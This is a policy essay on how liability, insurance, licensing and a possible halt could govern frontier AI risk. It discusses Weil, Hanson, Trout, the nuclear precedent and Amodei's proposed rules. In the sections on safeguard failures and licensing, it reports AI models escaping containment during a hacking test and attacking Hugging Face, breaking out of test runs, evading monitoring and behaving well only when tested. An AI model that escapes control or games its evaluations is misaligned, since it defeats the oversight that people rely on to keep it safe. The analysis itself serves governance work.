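*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

- *N* is the uncompensable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the company trained or deployed the system: the size of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
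- *CT* is all the compensable harm that the system could have been expected to cause.
- *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the risk, *EP* is 1. If they would cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of uncompensable harm, so the expected uncompensable harm, *N*, is $10 billion. It also has a 10% chance of a near miss that does $1 billion of damage. If this is the only compensable harm it might do, *EP* equals *EA*, and the expected compensable harm, *CT*, is $100 million. If the near miss happens, the victims' combined losses are ten times *CT*, so the jury awards ten times *N*, or $100 billion. Before the model's release, the developer would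 therefore expect to pay 10% of $100 billion, which equals *N*.

If the chance of catastrophe rose to one in 100, *N* would be $100 billion and the award would be $1 trillion. Anthropic's $230 billion in cash would cover less than a quarter of that, and it could pay the rest only by selling most of the company to new investors. If it couldn't find any, its expected payment would be 10% of $230 billion, or $23 billion, for a $100 billion risk. An award this large would recreate the judgment-proof problem that Weil designed it to solve.

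With one kind of near miss, the award is *N* divided by the near miss's probability, so rare near misses require enormous awards. If *N* is $100 billion, Anthropic could pay the award in cash only if the chance of a near miss were at least 43%.

Weil's example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At the official US value per life, *N* would be about $116 billion, and a near miss that had a 10% chance of happening would have to cost the developer $1.16 trillion. At $1 million per life, which is closer to what courts award, the same near miss would cost $82 billion, which Anthropic could pay. So whether the scheme can handle even a tiny risk of extinction depends on the value a court puts on a life.

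A legislator would have to define *CT* carefully. Weil calls it expected harm, but he describes the jury as estimating how much harm the system has actually done. Using actual harm in the first example would raise *CT* from $100 million to $1 billion and reduce the award from $100 billion to $10 billion. The developer would then expect to pay only $1 billion for its $10 billion risk.

The elasticities, *EP* and *EA*, direct the money towards the most worrying injuries. If a model did equal damage by giving bad tax advice and by hacking its way out of a test, and *EP* were 0.1 for the tax errors and 0.9 for the hacking, the hacking victims would receive nine times as much in punitive damages. The developer would then have much more reason to improve containment than tax advice. But a developer that prevented every compensable accident would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its model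 remained. Weil tells Filan that he worries about companies doing this.

### Objections to punitive damages

Trout has four objections to Weil's scheme:

- Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might be unconstitutional.
- Injuries connected to catastrophic risk may be hard to find.
- Juries' estimates would be improvised and would vary widely.
- The awards would send developers such a confusing signal that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

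Weil largely accepts the first. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the $100 billion award in the example is 100 times the victims' losses. He doesn't expect judges to change their approach on their own. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago for higher damages when wrongdoers often escape being sued, and courts didn't adopt the idea. Weil has more hope for legislatures, which could address part of the constitutional concern by warning companies in advance.

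Weil replies to the third objection that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors average out. That works only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $200 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $350 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $230 billion would pay either $50 billion or $230 billion, an average of $140 billion.

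Weil concedes much of the second objection in *The limits of liability* (2024), saying that his scheme would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce a warning first. A model might behave well until it could do something irreversible, or the first person to misuse it might succeed in making a deadly virus. Expecting to pay damages for near misses is enough to influence developers, even if no near miss ever happens. But if they expect no warnings, they have no damages to fear. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some dangerous behaviour does come to light early, though nobody can say how much.

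Weil also admits that developers could move to countries with weaker liability laws. Victims could still sue at home, but they would struggle to collect if the developer had few assets there. He suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce one another's court judgments. He thinks liability would have little influence on the leading developers if a state took them over, because governments often have immunity and respond more to politics than to costs.

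### Hanson's checklist for runaway AI

The economist Robin Hanson would give juries less to estimate. In Hanson's *Foom Liability*, "foom" means an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. He thinks that for every such disaster there would be many similar incidents that stopped short of it, so making those incidents expensive would also discourage the disaster. Owners would be strictly liable, and the damages *D* would be:

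*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *H* is the harm done, *M* and *F* are numbers that legislators choose, and *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a large change in the system's values, fighting its owner for control, and stealing other people's property.

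Suppose legislators set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 3. If an AI system lies to its owner and steals $5 million from strangers, it meets at least two conditions, so the owner owes at least ($10 million + $5 million) × 3², or $135 million. If the system met all eight conditions, the same theft would cost the owner $98 billion. *M* ensures that the owner still pays heavily if the system tried to seize control but did almost no damage.

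Hanson intended the policy as a compromise. If runaway AI is very unlikely, few developers will meet many of the conditions and the policy will cost little. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is far more worried than Hanson, said he could imagine the policy helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

The formula leaves more room for argument than it seems to. Weil tells Filan that many of the conditions are matters of degree, and that weighting them equally is arbitrary. In the example, deciding that the system was "self-improving" would triple the award. If *F* were 2 instead of 3, the largest award would fall from $98 billion to under $4 billion. Hanson's description of runaway AI also weakens his assumption about near misses. He describes a very large, secret innovation and owners who notice nothing wrong until it is too late. The faster and more secretly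 that happens, the fewer lesser incidents there will be to punish.

### Compulsory insurance

Hanson and Weil would both require insurance, because the threat of a large damages award does little to deter a developer that couldn't pay it. Under Weil's version, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer would have to buy that much coverage before releasing the model. The insurer would also give an overconfident developer a second opinion on the risk, and would lose money if that opinion was wrong.

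Insurance can't replace liability, because a company that doesn't have to compensate its victims has no liability to insure. In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI published comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that criticise the idea that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs of their harms.

Requiring more cover than insurers will sell would amount to a pause. CSIS describes how, in 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Iran's exports plummeted because nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability cover. If a regulator demanded $1 trillion of cover for a new AI model, 50 times the most that Trout thinks insurers might ever provide, no developer could release the model until insurers offered enough cover or the regulator lowered the requirement. A legislator who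 wanted to avoid a halt would have to require less.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes capping liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. For these events, the developer would be strictly liable and no one else in the supply chain would be liable, so insurers wouldn't have to cover several companies for the same accident. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay on its own. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and expects it would only make them scale back their activity.

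Those numbers are out of date. Anthropic's cash now exceeds $200 billion, so a cap well above its means would be many times what insurers could provide. If insurers could one day offer $20 billion, that would add less than a tenth to the cash Anthropic already has for paying claims. Compulsory insurance would do more for victims of small developers. For the largest developers, its main benefit would be inspection by an outside company with money at stake. In his later paper on insurance as regulation, Trout also proposes barring developers from meeting the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such an insurer adds no independent money or judgment.

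### Spreading the bill among developers and investors

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one AI developer can't fully compensate the victims of a disaster it causes, the others should cover the rest. Five companies with $300 billion each could then pay $1.5 trillion. That would cover a million deaths at $1 million each, but only about a tenth of the bill at the official value of a life. It is also about 9% of the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The total would be smaller if a disaster at one company reduced the wealth of the other four.

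Developers would also have a reason to watch one another, and their engineers understand the technology better than most regulators do. Friedman expects them to share safety tools and agree on audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. Each company's share of the bill would depend on its risk, but the measures he suggests, such as computing power and AI revenue, have little to do with how careful a company is. A developer that improved its containment would not pay less unless the formula also counted containment.

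Sharing costs could make developers more careless. Friedman's simplest solution is for the other developers to pay nothing until the company responsible has run out of money, which leaves that company's incentives unchanged. But he worries that bankruptcy could pass its models and staff to a less careful owner. The other developers could instead step in earlier and treat their payments as loans.

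Investors could also provide money for claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them interest every year. If a defined AI disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money for claims. Because the money would already be set aside, victims might not have to compete for it with the developer's cloud suppliers.

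Defining the disaster is difficult. A court judgment would identify the responsible company reliably but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might be a poor sign of real harm. Under the proposal, the two could be combined, with the event moving money into escrow and a court later releasing it.

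The bonds would raise small sums. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand 10% to 14% in interest. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise about $350 million to $500 million, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. Even $5 billion is about 2% of Anthropic's cash. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less interest, but on $100 million of cover the difference between 10% and 14% is only $4 million a year, which wouldn't persuade a developer to spend $3 billion on a precaution.

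Bond prices might still be informative. If nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would show investors thought the danger was greater than developers claimed. But investors can't lose more than they put in, so the price would reflect the chance of a payout, not how far the damage might exceed it.

### A government insurer that prices the risk

Trout proposes a government insurer with compulsory, risk-based fees for harms too large for any private fund to cover. Under this AI Disaster Insurance Program, a developer would pay before each training run above a certain size. Officials would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were in a regular survey. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee would not depend on a near miss, so it could cover catastrophes that come without warning.

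Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would counter this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the group predicted that only 15% would say so. The experts who said so earn a bonus. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so each expert has reason to think their honest answer will be more common than the group predicted. The method works only if most participants expect the others to be honest. Trout would therefore rely mainly on independent experts, ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and fine developers that colluded.

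But honest answers can still be wrong, and experts' estimates of the extinction risk range from well under 1% to more than half. At the official value of a life, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would produce a fee of $116 billion for a single training run. Few developers could pay that once, and none could pay it regularly. If experts put the risk per run anywhere near their estimates for AI as a whole, a fee that reflected that risk would stop development, as Soares intended his apocalypse insurance to do. Officials could avoid this by leaving extinction out of the calculation, but then developers would no longer be paying for the worst risk.

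Trout would spend the fees on AI safety research through quadratic financing, a method that rewards projects with many supporters. The government would add up the square roots of the contributions to a project, square the sum, and top up the project's funding to that amount. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. Each developer would have more reason to support research that its rivals also wanted.

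Governments have stepped in before when private insurers withdrew. The September 11 attacks in 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism, and the US government had to support the market. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear power.

### The nuclear precedent

In 1957 the US Congress had to decide whether to permit a nuclear power industry whose worst accident nobody could fully insure. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study had just estimated that a major reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage, although its authors thought such an accident extremely unlikely. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, less than 1% of the property damage. Companies told Congress they would leave the field if it didn't limit their liability.

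The Price-Anderson Act kept private companies in the nuclear power industry. Operators of large reactors had to buy $60 million of insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. Congress capped liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the estimated property damage from a severe reactor accident, not counting deaths.

Congress later moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. This is much like Friedman's shared liability, but with a cap. The industry has never needed the shared money, even after Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid about $71 million.

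The Fukushima accident shows how far a disaster could exceed that pool. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning at ¥23.4 trillion, then about $160 billion, or ten times the American pool. Japan had not capped the operator's liability, but it had required only ¥120 billion of cover, about 0.5% of that cost. The operator couldn't pay, so the state provided the money and is recovering much of it from power companies over decades. Unlimited liability gave victims a better legal claim, but their compensation still depended on the government being able to fund it.

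Opponents of a halt can point out that Congress's decision has turned out well so far. The United States has had nuclear electricity for nearly 70 years, and no accident there has come close to the 1957 estimate. Trout credits the industry's insurers and its self-inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with making plants safer. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

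But Price-Anderson didn't guarantee full compensation for the worst accident, and victims could only hope that Congress would provide more. The government set the fee for its cover by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate, so operators didn't pay less for running their plants more safely. Companies also needed a federal licence to build or run a reactor, so the precedent supports insurance combined with strict regulation, not insurance alone.

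Supporters of a halt can add that Japan survived to pay for Fukushima, and that Congress has never voted on whether to accept the risk from advanced AI.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it, because of what happened when insurers began covering cyberattacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers didn't know how often they happened or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

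Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and closer inspection risked driving customers to competitors. They mostly based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes reduced the customer's liability without making anyone safer, by discouraging investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff obtained the record.

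Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to insure, because a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents, which would give insurers and regulators the data that both lack.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require proven measures such as multi-factor authentication. Insurers can also attack an AI model in tests far more cheaply than they could stress-test a reactor. Even crude premiums that rise with a developer's size would discourage reckless expansion. Trout agrees that insurers will sometimes spend on legal defense rather than safety, and supports strict liability and disclosure laws to prevent this.

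His best evidence again comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. This shows that insurers can price a rare danger better than officials. But reactor designs changed slowly, while AI developers release new models within months.

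Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which AI developers would own together. It could pay for safety research that benefits them all, and no single company could control its board. If developers refused to form one, he would have the government require cover and make insurers provide it jointly. The nuclear industry has used both arrangements successfully. But American power companies were mostly regional monopolies when they began inspecting one another, so they didn't lose customers when a safety problem delayed them. AI developers compete fiercely, and a board of their representatives might be reluctant to slow them down.

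An insurer's financial interest also stops at its policy limit. An insurer that owes at most $20 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $20 billion or $20 trillion. It might still reduce the risk of extinction by requiring precautions against smaller accidents, if those precautions also helped prevent extinction. None of the repairs could compensate anyone for extinction, so they can help only by deterring developers from risking it.

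| Repair | Losses beyond one developer's means | Many claims from one fault | Losses victims can't now recover in law | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No new money | No new money | Removes the need to prove carelessness | Weak deterrent |
| Revised EU directive | No new money | No new money | Easier proof for individuals, not businesses | Weak deterrent |
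| Weil's punitive damages | Charges for the risk early, if the developer can pay | Charges for the risk early, if the developer can pay | Little effect | Deters only if developers expect near misses |
| Hanson's formula | Raises awards for lesser incidents | Raises awards for lesser incidents | Removes the need to prove carelessness | Deters only if developers expect near misses |
| Compulsory insurance | Perhaps $20 billion in a mature market | Pays up to the policy limit | No effect without liability | Inspections may help |
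| Shared liability | Perhaps over $1 trillion, if other developers stay solvent | Same pool of money | No effect without liability | Monitoring by rivals may help |
| Catastrophe bonds | Up to about $5 billion | Pays up to the sum invested | A measurable trigger could avoid a lawsuit | Weak deterrent |
| Government insurer | Trillions of dollars, if the state survives | Could pay what private insurers exclude | Could pay without a lawsuit | Fees deter without a near miss, if the estimates are sound |

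## Rules that stop individual AI systems

Most liability reforms still let a developer release a dangerous model if it is willing to risk paying damages. Under a licensing system, the developer needs a regulator's permission to release each model, and the regulator can refuse, as aviation authorities can with new aircraft. A legislator who thinks liability is too weak and a halt too drastic might prefer licensing.

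### When safety rules work better than liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability and regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers' limited ability to pay is a clear reason to prefer rules over liability when the potential harm is very large, because a regulator can require precautions even against losses that a developer could never pay for.

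A developer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody traces the harm to it. Even when victims sue, judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large losses because they consider "enormous" liability unfair, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to examine harmless models too. But only a few companies train frontier models. If five developers each submitted ten models a year and each examination cost $100 million, the total would be $5 billion a year. The examinations would be worth that cost if they lowered the annual chance of a $1 trillion accident by more than half a percentage point.

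The best argument for liability is weaker for frontier AI. It holds that a developer knows its own model better than any official does and can choose the cheapest precaution, but developers of frontier AI often don't know the risk either. Liability can even discourage a developer from testing for it, since an alarming result could become evidence against the developer in court, whereas a regulator can order the test.

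Society generally does best with both liability and regulation, as Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Suppose a regulator requires the same containment of every developer, but one developer knows that its model is unusually good at escaping. By spending another $2 billion, it could cut the chance of a $200 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%, lowering the expected harm by $3 billion. The regulator doesn't know enough to require this, but a strictly liable developer with $230 billion would pay for it. If the accident would instead cost $10 trillion, the same cut in probability would be worth $150 billion to society but only about $3.5 billion to the developer, which can't lose more than its $230 billion. A rule would then have to require any precaution that costs more than $3.5 billion.

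### Regulators first or courts first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a judgment, and most claims settle first, so judges rarely get to say what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. But van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law alongside regulation, because courts can judge new kinds of accidents that regulators did not foresee, and because companies would find it harder to win over courts in many states than one agency. Judges also treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that broke one would risk damages as well as a fine.

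Weil would put liability first. Officials understand frontier models less well than the companies do and have to estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury decides after a system has failed and can learn something about the risk from the failure. He also thinks rules work well for making companies adopt established precautions but poorly for making them look for new ones, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

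The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Under Weil's compulsory insurance, an insurer could stop a model by refusing to cover it, much as a regulator could. Weil also accepts direct rules for harms that lawsuits can't address. For example, if a company publishes a model, foreign developers learn from it, and a worried rival then rushes out something dangerous, no court would hold the first company liable.

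Weil's point about juries is sound for accidents that leave a working court. If a catastrophe comes without warning, no jury will ever have the better information, so somebody has to decide beforehand with worse information. Weil writes that no set of rules could ensure the safety of frontier AI, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. He means this as a criticism of regulators, but a supporter of a halt could fully agree with it.

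### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei said the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The rules in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the regulator about serious security incidents within 15 days (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

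Those proposals concentrated on release. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause but proposed legislation that would also cover what companies do with models internally. It has five principles, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
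2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models. Regulators could block a release, and also internal training or use, if they judged the risk unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help with research to improve future models.
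5. **Pacing.** Developers could not train or deploy a model beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants tort liability to continue alongside these rules. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that complying with the legislation should not protect a company from being sued. But he would hold companies liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, while Weil wants strict liability.

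thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the first two have enough force. He doesn't see how a legislator could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. Anthropic, he notes, wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one for its own use.

### What a waiting period would do

Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The delay would also give researchers time to test the new model and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic is starting with a 14-day trial on its own models.

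Suppose a developer now needs 120 days to build each new generation of models, and that AI researchers could one day cut this to 10 days. If work on each generation couldn't start until the last one had finished its wait, the number of generations per year would be:

| Waiting period | If each generation takes 120 days to build | If each takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 15.2 |
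| 60 days | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The wait would matter most if AI research sped up enormously. At today's pace it would have less effect than the table suggests, because people and older models could keep working during it. On these assumptions, even with a 90-day wait, a developer could produce new generations faster than it does now. This supports the claim by Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating".

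A developer could also try to avoid the wait. It applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so several small improvements might never trigger it. Anthropic's trial also exempts work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared a model for internal use. This exemption is sensible because a new model may be the best available tool for checking itself. But software that monitors a training run for safety might also help engineers make the run more efficient, so an evaluator would have to decide whether work on it was exempt.

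### One model's path to release

Suppose Amodei's principles became law and a developer planned to train a new model. If the risk assessment found that a foreign government could probably steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the regulator could refuse to let training begin until the company improved its security. Stopping is safest at this point because the model doesn't exist yet, but that also means nobody can test it.

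Heron's training starts in March. In May, the model crosses a threshold for helping to design viruses, and the developer must stop training unless its safeguards have kept pace. This rule works only if someone is testing the model during training, which is one reason to have evaluators inside the company.

Heron's training ends in June, and licensed testers examine it before the developer's staff can use it. If they find that Heron tries to get around its monitoring, the regulator can forbid internal use. If Heron passes, it can work on safety research at once but can't help build its successor until August or September.

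In October the developer applies to sell Heron, and testers bypass its safeguards against hacking. The regulator blocks the release. The developer can fix the problem and apply again. Meanwhile, it may still use Heron internally unless the regulator forbids that too.

Once Heron is on sale, the regulator could order the developer to withdraw it. This would work if customers used Heron through the developer's own computers, but it would do little if the developer had published the weights or someone had stolen a copy.

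### Powers that governments already have

Few rules today can stop an individual AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could keep Heron off the European market, but the developer could still train it and use it internally in California. Illinois relies on audits under SB 315, which Anthropic supported. An auditor might expose a company that ignored its own safety plan, but somebody would still have to act on the findings to stop the model.

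The US federal government has already stopped individual models by using export-control law, which was written for another purpose. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to comply (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The department lifted the ban on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic had adjusted its safeguards (The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*).

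A government can take a model away from its users within hours, but export controls govern who may have a technology, not whether it is safe. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believes officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, this workaround revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and without a published standard or a public hearing, outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

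Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to put such powers into law. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill includes an emergency shutdown power and a licensing scheme for the largest developers. It would also permanently override state rules and leave enforcement to a single under secretary of commerce. If this official chose not to enforce the law, thezvi points out, nobody else could.

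Passing any strong bill would be difficult. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says Democrats will have 56 of the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get the rest. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

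### When refusals add up to a halt

Anthropic objected in June that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company doubts that any developer can make safeguards that nobody can get around. If it is right, a regulator that required perfect safeguards would refuse every model, which would have the same effect as a halt even if Congress called it something else.

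Refusing permission to train a model would stop development, but if the regulator refused only releases, companies could keep building stronger models for their own use. The Economist warns that the few people with access would then gain great power, and that the public would face a sudden leap in capability when companies finally released the models.

The burden of proof matters even more. When nobody knows how to show whether a model is safe, the regulator must refuse it if the developer has to prove safety, but will end up approving it if the regulator has to prove danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. Common Dreams says this draft would have restricted the government's power to block models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Under that draft, a regulator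 who was unsure whether a model was dangerous would nearly always have to allow its release.

A regulator could also cause a partial halt without meaning to. If it needed 90 days to examine each model and could examine two at once, it would finish about eight a year. If five developers each submitted three models, nearly half of them would still be waiting at the end of the first year.

### How the safeguards could fail

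A dangerous model might pass its tests. If each of Claude's three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was one in 47,000 across the 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed. At that rate, a licensed tester who repeated such a test 10,000 times would have only a 19% chance of seeing a break-in. More runs would make rare behaviour easier to detect, but they wouldn't expose a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

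Alek Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do in future. They warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". That approval might be worse than none if it made the public less watchful or led a jury to believe the company had been careful.

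An AI system can also cause harm before its developer releases it. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping an internal test of their hacking ability. A rule that applied only to releases would have come too late, because the safety test itself created the danger. A regulator would therefore need to check the containment before the test began. OpenAI reported the escape to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but reporting an escape afterwards can only help prevent later ones.

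Evaluators may come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check. In September, when Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a voluntary commitment, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff beside them would eventually apply to join the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they oversee, but the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November proposal would supply the legal force that Karpf found missing, but would not by itself close the pay gap. According to thezvi, companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

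Rules can also go out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that an AI system's abilities depend not only on training but increasingly on the software around its models and the computing power used to run them. A developer could combine two approved models into a system that does something neither could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of setting a threshold for each model. American law already takes a similar approach to financial firms whose products change quickly. Anthropic's framework partly does this, since it counts a company's revenue and research spending, but it also uses a fixed amount of training computation. Anthropic would review the thresholds at least once a year.

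### Too weak or too strong

Sanders and Casar think Amodei's rules would only slow down something that Congress should forbid. Bullock likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. He suggests testing this by writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

These complaints reflect a disagreement about whether developers can control the risk at all. Amodei says the danger depends on how people build AI, and that good choices can make it "very small". If he is right, a regulator can approve only the careful projects. thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If nobody can yet build a very capable model safely, reviewing applications one by one helps only if the regulator is willing to refuse them all.

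Other critics fear a regulator with that much power. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubts that one licensing body could understand every risk from a technology with so many uses, and expects the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on that body. He would have private organisations do much of the checking of safety claims. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that the security risks are real but warns that control over frontier AI could end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". The June order gives both critics some support, since officials imposed it without explanation and dropped it 18 days later.

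Blocking an American model might also achieve little if a Chinese company soon published one as capable. The Economist estimated in July that restrictions would gain "months, or a year at most". Even a few months might be enough to fix known software flaws before attackers could exploit them, but the delay would not help with a danger that nobody knows how to fix. The magazine proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to accept and that industry bodies do the testing under government oversight, as in finance and electric power. Such bodies would have more expertise than a new agency, but they would also be closer to the companies they judged, which worries Karpf.

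## Weighing what a halt costs against what it prevents

Suppose a legislator concludes that liability, insurance and licensing would all leave too much danger. The costs of a halt could still exceed the harm it prevents, so the legislator needs a way to compare the two.

### The break-even calculation

Let Δ*p* be the amount by which a halt lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *B* the benefits people give up during the halt, and *R* the expected harm from any new danger the halt creates. The halt is worthwhile if:

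Δ*p* × *L* > *B* + *R*

Nobody knows the true values, but assumed ones can show how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction to justify its cost. Suppose that a one-year worldwide halt costs $2 trillion, a little under 2% of annual world output, and creates no new danger. Suppose also that each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, far less than the official US value of $14.2 million. Extinction would then cost $8 quadrillion. To break even, the halt would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.975%. At the official US value of a life, a reduction of less than 0.002 points would be enough.

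That leaves out medicine. If AI would have saved 6 million lives during the year, about a tenth of all deaths, the halt has to save at least that many in expectation. Counting only people alive today, that is 0.075% of 8 billion, so the halt breaks even at 0.075 percentage points. At $1 million per life, the two costs total $8 trillion, which puts the break-even point at 0.1 percentage points.

How hard this test is to pass depends on the estimate of the risk. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 10% only has to believe that the year's halt would remove a hundredth of the risk, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% has to believe that it would remove more than a quarter.

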